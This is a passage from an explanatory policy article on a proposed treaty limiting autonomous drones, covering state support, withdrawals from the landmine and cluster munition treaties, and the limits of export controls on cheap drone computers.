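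A binding treaty would have many members. The Future of Life Institute counts more than 100 countries that support one, including all of Latin America and 31 African states. Its 2026 polls found 87% support in Germany and 94% in the United Kingdom, though respondents did not have to weigh a treaty against the needs of an army at war.

A drone treaty would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons in the next few years if Russia, Ukraine, the United States and China stayed out. Russia and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both have used cluster munitions in their war. A drone treaty could still stop companies in member states from supplying those armies, and it would give lawyers and journalists a clear standard to apply to everyone.

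Recent withdrawals show that states can abandon such treaties when they have a hostile neighbour. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty. According to ThePrint, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the same pressure at the A Coruña summit, saying that Russia and China were "moving very fast" on military AI.

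The five governments that left the landmine treaty gave six months' notice and withdrew openly instead of laying mines in secret, so the treaty did restrain them until they were out. Most members have stayed. Ukraine's case is more worrying. The treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war, but in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. A similar clause in a drone treaty might therefore not hold during the kind of war it was written for.

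Finland's position suggests that governments do not treat all weapons alike. In September 2025, two months after giving notice that it would leave the landmine treaty, it joined the 42 states that called the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons ready for negotiation, while Poland and the three Baltic states did not join. States that fear a Russian invasion would probably accept a treaty more readily if it allowed drones that hunt tanks, as the landmine treaty allows anti-vehicle mines.

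### Controls on chips, and armed groups

Export controls do not need Russia's consent, but the computers in these drones are cheap and easy to resell. The Nvidia module recovered in Ukraine starts at $249, so computers for 10,000 drones would cost about $2.5 million, which is easy to split among many buyers. If better enforcement tripled the module's price to $747, a $300 Molniya with that computer would cost $1,047 instead of $549. Russia could buy about half as many for the same money. That reduction would be worth achieving, but each drone would still cost far less than a $50,000 loitering munition.

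Stricter controls would also affect the students and companies that use the same modules in farm robots and cameras. Sellers could ask for more information about large orders and refuse customers who won't give it. Acheson reports that during an online consultation on the Geneva draft in January 2026, one delegation wanted governments to oversee the relevant supply chains. The final text did not even cover transfers of finished weapons.

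Armed groups are harder to stop in this way because they need fewer drones. France warns in its submission that such groups could use off-the-shelf civilian technology, and that mastering a few key technologies may be enough. It suggests using AI to search customs data and trade flows for illegal arms deliveries. That might reveal an order for 10,000 modules, but a group that wanted 50 would spend only about $12,000, and customs officers would have no reason to notice an order that small.

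To prevent small attacks, governments would probably do better to concentrate on explosives and detonators, which have fewer innocent uses than small computers and are already controlled in most countries. Governments can also guard their own stocks of drones and make it a crime to supply drones to armed groups. A treaty could require both, and this would be useful even without an agreed standard of human control.
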